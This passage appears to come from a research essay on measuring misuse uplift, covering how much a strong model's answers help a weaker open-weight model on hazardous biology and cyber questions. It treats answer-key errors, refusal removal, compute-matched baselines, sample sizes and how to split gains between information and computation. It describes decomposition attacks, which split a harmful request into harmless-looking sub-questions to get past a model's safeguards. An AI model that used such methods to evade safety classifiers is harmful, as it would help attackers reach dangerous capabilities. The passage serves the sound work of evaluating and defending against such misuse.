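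The later results make it unlikely that the answer key has as many errors as in the worst case. With help from Gemini 2.5, which had no part in setting the key, Qwen2.5-72B chose the keyed answer on 88% of the questions. So either most of the keyed answers are right or Gemini shares most of the errors. Models' scores on BSD also correlate strongly with their general ability in biology, which suggests that the key is mostly right, though more capable models might also share more mistakes with the three models that set it.

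Expert review of 50 questions would settle the matter and take far less work than reviewing 4,800 candidates. The experts could use the weak model's wrong answers to decide where to start. A model that guesses will spread its answers over several options, so five identical "wrong" answers suggest either a consistent misconception or an error in the answer key.

### The same help, different uplift

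Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four much larger open-weight models in the weak role, using six sub-questions per task. The uplift columns are in percentage points.

| Weak model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 85% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | +10 | 88% | +20 |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | +26 | 83% | +33 |
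| Llama-3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | +37 | 81% | +47 |

The assisted scores for either strong model are within 7 points of each other, while the unaided scores differ by as much as 39 points, so almost all of the variation in uplift comes from the baseline. A developer who tested GPT-5 only with Llama would report a serious risk, and one who tested it only with Qwen3-235B would report none.

A model can also gain more uplift than another and still have a lower final success rate. GPT-5 raised the success rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen by about 20 points, to 45%, and that of Qwen2.5-72B by only 10 points, to 78%. An attacker would still prefer the larger model, so evaluators should report the success rates with and without help as well as the difference between them.

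Qwen3-235B's high unaided score is partly a result of how the questions were selected. BSD includes only questions that DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, both open-weight models, answered "correctly" when they set the key. This excludes any question that only a closed model answered correctly at that stage, although such questions would be the clearest source of uplift for somebody who already has the best downloadable model. If the Qwen3 that set the key was the 235-billion-parameter version, it chose the keyed answer to every question once, but its later score of 73% shows that it did not do so reliably.

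### Refusals by the weak model

Brown and colleagues note that Llama and Kimi K2 scored lower on their own partly because they refused some questions. These refusals conflict with their assumption that the weak model has no safeguards.

Because a refusal scores zero, compliance is a third possible source of measured uplift, besides knowledge and computation. It was probably behind Claude 3 Haiku's gain on the hacking scripts, and for Llama the effect could be much larger. If a model answers a share $c$ of the questions and is right on a share $a$ of those it answers, its score is

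$$r_{\text{weak}} = c \times a.$$

Very different values of $c$ and $a$ could produce Llama's 34%. The next table shows what the uplift would be if Llama answered every question, assuming the refused questions are as hard as the others and the assisted scores stay the same.

| Share Llama answered alone | Accuracy on those answers | Uplift from GPT-5 without refusals | Uplift from Gemini 2.5 without refusals |
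|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 37 points | 47 points |
| 75% | 45% | 26 points | 36 points |
| 50% | 68% | 3 points | 13 points |

In the last row, Llama would resemble Qwen2.5-72B, and nearly all of the apparent uplift from GPT-5 would come from compliance. The assisted scores limit how many questions Llama could have refused in the assisted runs. To score 81% with Gemini's help, Llama must have answered at least 81% of the questions, but its unassisted score would allow it to have refused as many as 66% when working alone.

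Whether this gain counts as misuse uplift depends on what the attacker could do without the strong model. An attacker can train away Llama's refusals and doesn't need GPT-5 for that purpose. Let $r^{\circ}$ stand for a success rate measured after the evaluators have removed the weak model's refusals, and let $r_{\text{same}}$ be the success rate of the one-model run, as before. The uplift then has three parts:

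$$r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}} = \left(r_{\text{attack}} - r^{\circ}_{\text{same}}\right) + \left(r^{\circ}_{\text{same}} - r^{\circ}_{\text{weak}}\right) + \left(r^{\circ}_{\text{weak}} - r_{\text{weak}}\right).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the strong model's answers, the second is the effect of the procedure with its extra computation, and the third is the effect of compliance. The first bracket is a fair comparison only if the weak model rarely refuses during the assisted run. Using the same compliant version of the weak model in every run is simpler and makes the third bracket zero.

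Retraining could also damage the model's abilities and so lower the baseline again. Evaluators can check for this damage with harmless questions, as Nikolić and colleagues did. Evaluators who cannot retrain the model should at least report its refusal rate in each run. Reporting only accuracy on the answered questions is a weaker substitute, because a model may refuse the hardest questions or the easiest.

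### What a 7-billion-parameter baseline measures now

Qwen2.5-7B dates from 2024, and attackers can now download far more capable models. The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of about three months, according to its *Open-weight models* (2026).

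The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity.

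Some of the strong models in the BSD experiments are no longer ahead of what an attacker can download. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scores 145.8, which is higher than the two models that helped Qwen2.5-7B most, o3-mini (141.6) and a late version of GPT-4o (129.4). The index measures general ability, so a model with a lower score could still know more about a particular area of biology.

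Few individuals can run the largest open-weight models at home, but this is a weak reason to use a small baseline. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. If that trend has continued, an attacker with one such card can now run something close to the frontier models of autumn 2025. They could run better models by renting larger machines.

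Refusals don't change this much, at least in cybersecurity. AISI reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but it completed the evaluation after a few retries. AISI also warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other capabilities, so the lag in hazardous biology could be longer or shorter.

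A baseline from Qwen2.5-7B can still show whether a strong safeguarded model's answers to harmless-looking questions give another model useful information it lacks, so it is reasonable for testing safeguards. But it is poor evidence of how much the strong model adds to an attacker's options in 2026. The appropriate baseline for that is the best open-weight model available at the time, with its refusals removed.

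Using such a baseline would require new questions, because Qwen3-235B already answers 73% of the present set. The answer key would also have to come from human experts or closed helpful-only models, since requiring open-weight models to agree on an answer excludes the most informative questions. Because the lag is only four to seven months, the new set would soon become too easy for the next open-weight models. Evaluators would have to rebuild it regularly and report the date and the weak model with every uplift figure.

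### How many questions a comparison needs

Even an unbiased baseline is imprecise on a small set. If a model answers 30% of 50 questions correctly in a single run, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 43%, which includes both blind guessing and a substantial ability. With the 15 cybersecurity questions, the standard error at the same score is almost 12 points.

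Repeated runs help only in part, because they reduce the luck in each answer but not the luck in which questions the set happens to contain. Let $n$ be the number of questions and $m$ the number of runs. If $V_b$ is the variance between questions (some are easier for the model than others) and $V_w$ the variance between runs of the same question, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_b + V_w/m}{n}}.$$

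For a model that scores 30% on 50 questions, the benefit of repetition depends on how consistent its answers are:

| Model's behaviour | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right or always wrong on a given question | 6.5 points | 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| Half of the variance is between questions | 6.5 points | 5.0 points | 4.6 points |
| The same 30% chance on every question | 6.5 points | 2.9 points | 0 |

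Brown and colleagues report uncertainties of 2 to 4 points for most of the larger models' scores. A single run of 50 questions would give standard errors of about 5 to 7 points at those scores, so the published figures seem to reflect mainly the variation between runs. They describe how precisely the researchers measured performance on these 50 questions, and the uncertainty about performance on hazardous biology questions in general is larger.

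Comparing two scores is even harder. Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 40%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each method gets its own sample of questions, they need about 350 questions per method. With 50 per method, the standard error of the difference is 9.5 percentage points, almost as large as the 10-point difference they want to detect.

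Evaluators can reduce this number by giving both methods the same questions and comparing the results question by question, because a question that is difficult for both no longer adds noise. If help corrects 15% of the answers and spoils 5%, about 155 questions are enough to detect the same 10-point difference. If it corrects 20% and spoils 10%, they need about 230. The uplift figures for BSD already compare scores on the same questions, but readers can calculate the uncertainty of the paired comparison only if the evaluators publish which questions each method answered correctly.

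At the survival rates of the BSD filters, producing 155 questions would take roughly 15,000 to 23,000 candidates, and producing 350 would take roughly 34,000 to 52,000. A language model can write that many, but later candidates may repeat earlier topics and add less information. Experts would need to check only the questions that pass the filters.

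## Matching compute budgets and combining the controls

A larger question set makes an uplift figure more precise but does not provide the missing rate $r_{\text{weak}}^{B}$, the weak model's success rate when used alone with the attack's whole budget. The same-model control estimates this rate only for decomposition. A fair baseline is the best result an attacker could get from the weak model with the same resources. To estimate that baseline, evaluators have to choose which uses of computation to try and what counts as "the same resources".

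### What eight GPU-hours add to a weak model

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker could improve an open-weight model without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model from 2024, as an agent that runs commands, reads the results and continues, normally for up to 20 rounds. The tasks came from three sets of hacking-competition puzzles, where the solver must find a hidden string called a flag. The easiest set, InterCode CTF, draws on a competition for high-school students. The researchers removed 10 unsolvable tasks from it and kept 54 for development and 36 for testing. The two harder sets were Cybench, with 40 tasks, and NYU CTF, with 200.

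"Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents" compared five ways to improve an agent: repeated sampling, more rounds of interaction, iterative prompt refinement, self-training and iterative workflow refinement. The budget was 8 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, which cost less than $36. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the InterCode test tasks in a single attempt. The best method within the budget raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%.

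Repeated sampling did almost as well as the best method, iterative prompt refinement. After ten attempts, repeated sampling left an average of 7.3 of the 36 tasks unsolved, compared with 6.7 for iterative prompt refinement. The budget allowed up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds each, but only 5 attempts of 50 rounds each. Self-training used so much of the budget that it left enough for at most three attempts.

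An uplift figure can therefore mislead. If a strong model's help raised this agent's score from 58% to 75%, the formula would give 17 points of uplift, even though the attacker could have scored higher without that help by spending a small sum on more inference compute.

Extra computation seems to have helped much less on the harder sets, at least when the agent used it for longer attempts. Raising the limit from 10 to 30 rounds increased the average number of tasks solved per run from 17.3 to 20.9 on InterCode, but only from 2.0 to 2.5 on Cybench and from 5.1 to 6.8 on NYU CTF. If a strong model's help had raised the Cybench score to 20 out of 40, longer attempts by the weak model would have been unlikely to explain the gain.

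With only 36 test tasks, the standard error of the improved score is about 6.5 points. Wei and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals from the variation between runs alone, so the published intervals are narrower than this standard error implies.

### Cyber scores at larger token budgets

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular report that models released since November 2025 benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual compute budget. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

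Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. A decomposition attack with twelve sub-questions makes 14 calls. If a weak model improved at the same rate, a budget 14 times as large would add about 20 points without any help, so extra computation alone could produce a gain of the size that Brown and colleagues attribute to GPT-5. But AISI's example concerns long hacking tasks, and there is no reason to expect the same rate of improvement on short biology questions.

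AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of extra compute by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. For the best current models, the horizon on narrow cyber tasks rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. In another set of tests, AISI found that models were still making progress at budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

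Newer models also gained more from extra computation than older ones. A compute-matched baseline from a 2024 model is therefore likely to understate what a current open-weight model could do alone. However, most of these results come from closed models, so evaluators would have to measure the gain from extra computation for whichever open-weight model they use as the attacker.

### Why the baseline depends on a checker

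Wei and colleagues excluded stronger models and hints because outside information would make it unclear whether the risk came from the agent or from the source of that information. But their agent did receive one kind of outside information, which was feedback from the test software on whether a flag was correct. An agent can use such feedback to reach a correct answer through a series of guesses. Zhao and colleagues' theorem about computation and knowledge excludes programs that check answers, so its ceiling does not apply here.

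The usual score for repeated attempts is again pass@k. If a model has made $k_0$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeeded, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{k_0-c}{k}}{\binom{k_0}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 12 runs, pass@1 is 25%. For four attempts,

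$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - \frac{\binom{9}{4}}{\binom{12}{4}} = 1 - \frac{126}{495} \approx 0.75.$$

An attacker benefits from the 75% only if they can tell which attempt worked. In hacking they often can, because they either gain access or don't. A multiple-choice biology question gives no sign of which answer is correct. A model that guesses blindly among four options has a pass@14 of 98%, which is higher than any assisted score in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

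Without a checker, the model can take a vote among its answers. Voting doesn't improve blind guesses, but it helps if the model picks the right option more often than any other. For example, if the model picks the right option 40% of the time and each of the three others 20%, a vote among three attempts raises its score to about 45%, and a vote among very many makes it almost always right. If a wrong option is the most popular, voting lowers the score. Voting is therefore a suitable matched baseline for multiple-choice questions, and evaluators should also try longer reasoning.

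McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Letting models submit further answers added 25.2 points when they received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they did not. Both figures are generous, because the researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most of the benchmarks. The fall was largest on a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

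They also split a fixed number of tokens into ten attempts instead of one. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam, measured by pass@k, rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath's mathematics problems it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Evaluators who try only repeated attempts could therefore set the baseline too low even when the token counts match.

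The right baseline depends on the test's format as well as its subject. BSD's cybersecurity questions are multiple-choice, so within the test a vote is a fair use of the budget. But a real attacker could run a program and see whether it worked, so a vote understates what they could achieve alone. If the evaluators allow a checker, they must allow it in both conditions, because fourteen checked attempts by the weak model are not comparable with an assisted attack that submits one final answer.

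Some targets also permit only one attempt. Wei and colleagues distinguish systems that an attacker can reset, such as a program on their own computer, from those that retain the effects of earlier actions, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. For the second kind, they use the single-attempt score and count only improvements the attacker can make beforehand or within that attempt.

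### Calls, tokens, operations, money and time

"The same budget" can mean at least five different things:

| Held equal | What becomes comparable | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Number of requests | Length of the answers and size of the models |
| Tokens | Amount of text read and written | Computation per token |
| Arithmetic operations | Computation itself | Price and speed |
| Money | What an attacker can afford | Access to free or discounted hardware |
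| Time | What an attacker can do before a deadline | Number and speed of the machines |

Brown and colleagues limit the number of calls to the strong model, whether an attack makes its twelve requests in six parallel streams of two rounds or in three rounds of four. This makes the attacks comparable with one another from the developer's point of view, but it does not match them to the weak baseline.

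Matching tokens is a better test of whether an elaborate procedure helps only because it uses more computation. *PACEbench* (2025), a test of practical hacking ability, compares an agent that works through a task in separate stages with another agent called CAI. The staged agent used about 28% more tokens on average, which the paper describes as worthwhile because the work was more thorough. Evaluators could give CAI 28% more tokens to check how much of any advantage the staged agent had came from the extra tokens. At the rate in AISI's illustration, that would add less than 2 points to CAI's score, so a large advantage would need another explanation.

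Evaluators also need to define which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues count the text the model reads, its hidden reasoning and its output. An agent that rereads a long history at every step can use millions of tokens while writing relatively few, so limiting only output could give very different results from limiting the total. Counting arithmetic operations instead would account for differences in model size, if evaluators know the sizes of both models.

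Money is easier to observe and closer to what limits an attacker. AISI reports that its cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposes measuring *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a weak model alone costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, while an assisted attempt costs $3 and succeeds 60% of the time. The weak model alone then costs $10 per success and the assisted attack costs $5, even though each assisted attempt costs six times as much. If the weak model never succeeds, its cost per success has no finite value, and a larger budget would help only if it produced a first success.

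The cost per success also varies with the budget for each attempt. In the tests by AISI and Irregular, it first fell as the budget rose, because more attempts had time to finish, then rose as the agents spent tokens on attempts that had already gone wrong. Comparing two models at one arbitrary budget could therefore favour either one. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing each model at the budget where its cost per success is lowest.

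### When faster computation is part of the help

Matching compute would leave out some of the help that the attacker received. Brown and colleagues count the developer's faster hardware as uplift even for an attacker who holds an identical copy of the model. At the speeds in their example, a million tokens would take about 12 days on the attacker's machine and less than three hours on the developer's. If both copies were given equal tokens, they would score the same and the measured uplift would be zero, even though an attacker with a one-day deadline might succeed only with the developer's service.

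They apply the same argument to tools. A developer may let the model search private data, connect it to other software or give it a longer memory, and an attacker who gets past the safeguards can benefit from all of these.

Whether extra computation is a confound therefore depends on what the evaluators want to know. If they want to know whether the strong model's answers contain knowledge or skill that the weak model lacks, they should hold computation equal. If they want to know how much access to the service helps a particular attacker, they should keep the attacker's resources, such as money and time, the same and let the amount of computation differ, so that any speed advantage counts as part of the help.

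How strong the speed argument is depends on what attackers can buy elsewhere. Renting an H100 costs about $4.50 an hour in Wei and colleagues' study, so few attackers with a modest budget would have to wait for a slow home computer. However, attackers cannot rent private data. Information from that data should also count as knowledge in the decomposition of uplift, even though it arrives through a tool.

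The source of the uplift affects which safeguards would work. Rate limits on accounts would reduce an advantage in speed but would do little about a single answer that contains a decisive fact.

### A human trial with equal hours

Trials with people usually measure the value of access as a whole. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Both groups had the same amount of time, 39 four-hour sessions, to complete five laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. The researchers did not try to match computation, which would make little sense for the internet-only group.

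Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the central sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result could reflect either a considerable benefit or a considerable disadvantage. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, so the trial had much less statistical power than intended. When they pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

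The participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. They also tended to get further through each procedure. But those who used more tokens per session were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is only weak evidence against a simple effect of computation, because people may consult a model more when they are struggling.

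This trial and the tests with two models measure different things. The developers' safety classifiers were switched off in the trial, so participants did not need to split up a request to get past them. Participants also had to carry out physical work, which a multiple-choice test omits. Hong and colleagues point to the gap between models' high benchmark scores and their modest effect in the laboratory. The models date from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

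The comparison group had no language model, whereas an attacker in 2026 can download one. A third group with the internet and a good open-weight model would show how much of the benefit requires a closed model. This group would serve the same purpose as a strong baseline built on a weaker model in an automated test.

### Six scores on the same questions

In an automated test, evaluators can run all of the controls on one set of questions. The scores below are invented. They assume multiple-choice questions, a weak model with its refusals removed, and new runs that were not used to select the questions. Each condition except the two single-answer conditions gets roughly the same number of tokens from the weak model.

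| Condition | Score | Assisted score minus this one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, one direct answer | 25% | +35 points |
| Weak model, matched attempts and a vote | 30% | +30 points |
| Weak model, decomposing alone | 33% | +27 points |
| Weak model with uninformative answers of equal length | 27% | +33 points |
| Weak model with the strong model's answers | 60% | – |
| Helpful-only strong model, one direct answer | 80% | −20 points |

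The 35-point difference is the misuse uplift. The gain over an attacker who uses the compute budget for repeated attempts is 30 points, and the same-model control gives 27 points.

Uninformative answers test whether extra text helps regardless of its content, as filler did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. Evaluators could give the weak model the strong model's answers to unrelated sub-questions, cut to the same length. In the example, this text adds only 2 points to the direct-answer score, so the other 33 points of uplift must come from the content of the strong model's relevant answers. The weak model's own sub-answers add 6 points more than the filler, presumably because they help it organise what it already knows.

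This control can fail if the irrelevant paragraphs distract the weak model and lower its score to, for example, 15%. The difference from the assisted score would then grow to 45 points, 10 of which would come only from the distraction. Evaluators can detect this by comparing the control's score with the direct answer's score.

The helpful-only model's score shows how much ability the attack failed to extract. If the assisted model scores higher than the helpful-only model, either the extra computation or the combination of the two models added something that a single direct answer lacks. Running the helpful-only model with the attack's full compute budget would help distinguish these explanations.

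Subtracting the highest unaided score, here 33%, gives a cautious uplift estimate of 27 points. But the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be high partly by luck, which makes the uplift look too small. Evaluators can correct for this by choosing the best unaided method on half of the questions and measuring its score on the other half.

The unaided scores could also differ much more. If the weak model reached 58% by voting but only 33% by decomposing alone, comparison with the same-model control would make the strong model's contribution look large, even though an attacker could get almost the same result by voting with the weak model. One compute-matched condition therefore cannot replace all the others.

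### Why the order of subtraction matters

Even with perfect measurements, there may be no single correct way to divide a gain in points between the strong model's information and the extra computation. To see why, evaluators need four scores for the weak model, with and without the strong model's answers, at both low and high levels of computation. To measure the missing combination, the strong model's answers with little computation, they could give the weak model those answers but make it choose an option immediately, without reasoning.

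Let $r_{00}$ be the score with neither, $r_{01}$ the score with extra computation only, $r_{10}$ the score with the strong model's information only and $r_{11}$ the score with both. Then

$$r_{11} - r_{00} = (r_{10} - r_{00}) + (r_{01} - r_{00}) + I,$$

where $I = r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00}$ is the *interaction*, the part of the gain that neither source produces alone. The table gives two invented cases with the same total gain of 35 points.

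| | Each makes the other more useful | Each can replace the other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 25% |
| Extra computation only | 30% | 55% |
| Strong model's information only | 40% | 55% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |
| Interaction | +15 points | −25 points |
| Split if computation comes first | 5 computation, 30 information | 30 computation, 5 information |
| Split if information comes first | 20 computation, 15 information | 5 computation, 30 information |

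The left-hand case could arise when a question requires both an unfamiliar fact and several steps of reasoning. More reasoning helps little without the fact, and the fact is less useful without more reasoning. Computation appears to add 5 points if the evaluators add it first, but 20 if they add it after the information. Both figures are correct, because the second includes the 15 points that the weak model gains only when it has both the information and the extra computation.

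In the right-hand case, the weak model could have worked out most of what the strong model provided. Either source alone is then enough for most of the gain, and whichever is added first is credited with nearly all of it. Evaluators should expect this on compute-limited questions, where the strong model mainly saves the weak model some computation.

It is more useful to choose the order based on the decision at hand than to average the two orders. The average, which in the left-hand case gives 22.5 points to information and 12.5 to computation, doesn't correspond to any choice that a developer or an attacker faces. A developer considering whether to restrict a model should usually count computation first, because attackers can buy computation whether or not they have access to the model. The remaining 30 points in the left-hand case, or 5 in the right-hand case, are what attackers would lose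 under a complete restriction. Somebody who wants to know how much more dangerous the same answers become as computation gets cheaper should count information first.

The interaction is hard to measure because its error combines the errors of four scores. In the left-hand case, if each score came from a separate sample of 50 questions, the standard error of the interaction would be about 13 points, nearly as large as the 15-point interaction. Using the same questions in all four conditions would usually reduce the error, but a set the size of BSD would probably still be too small to show reliably which case applied.
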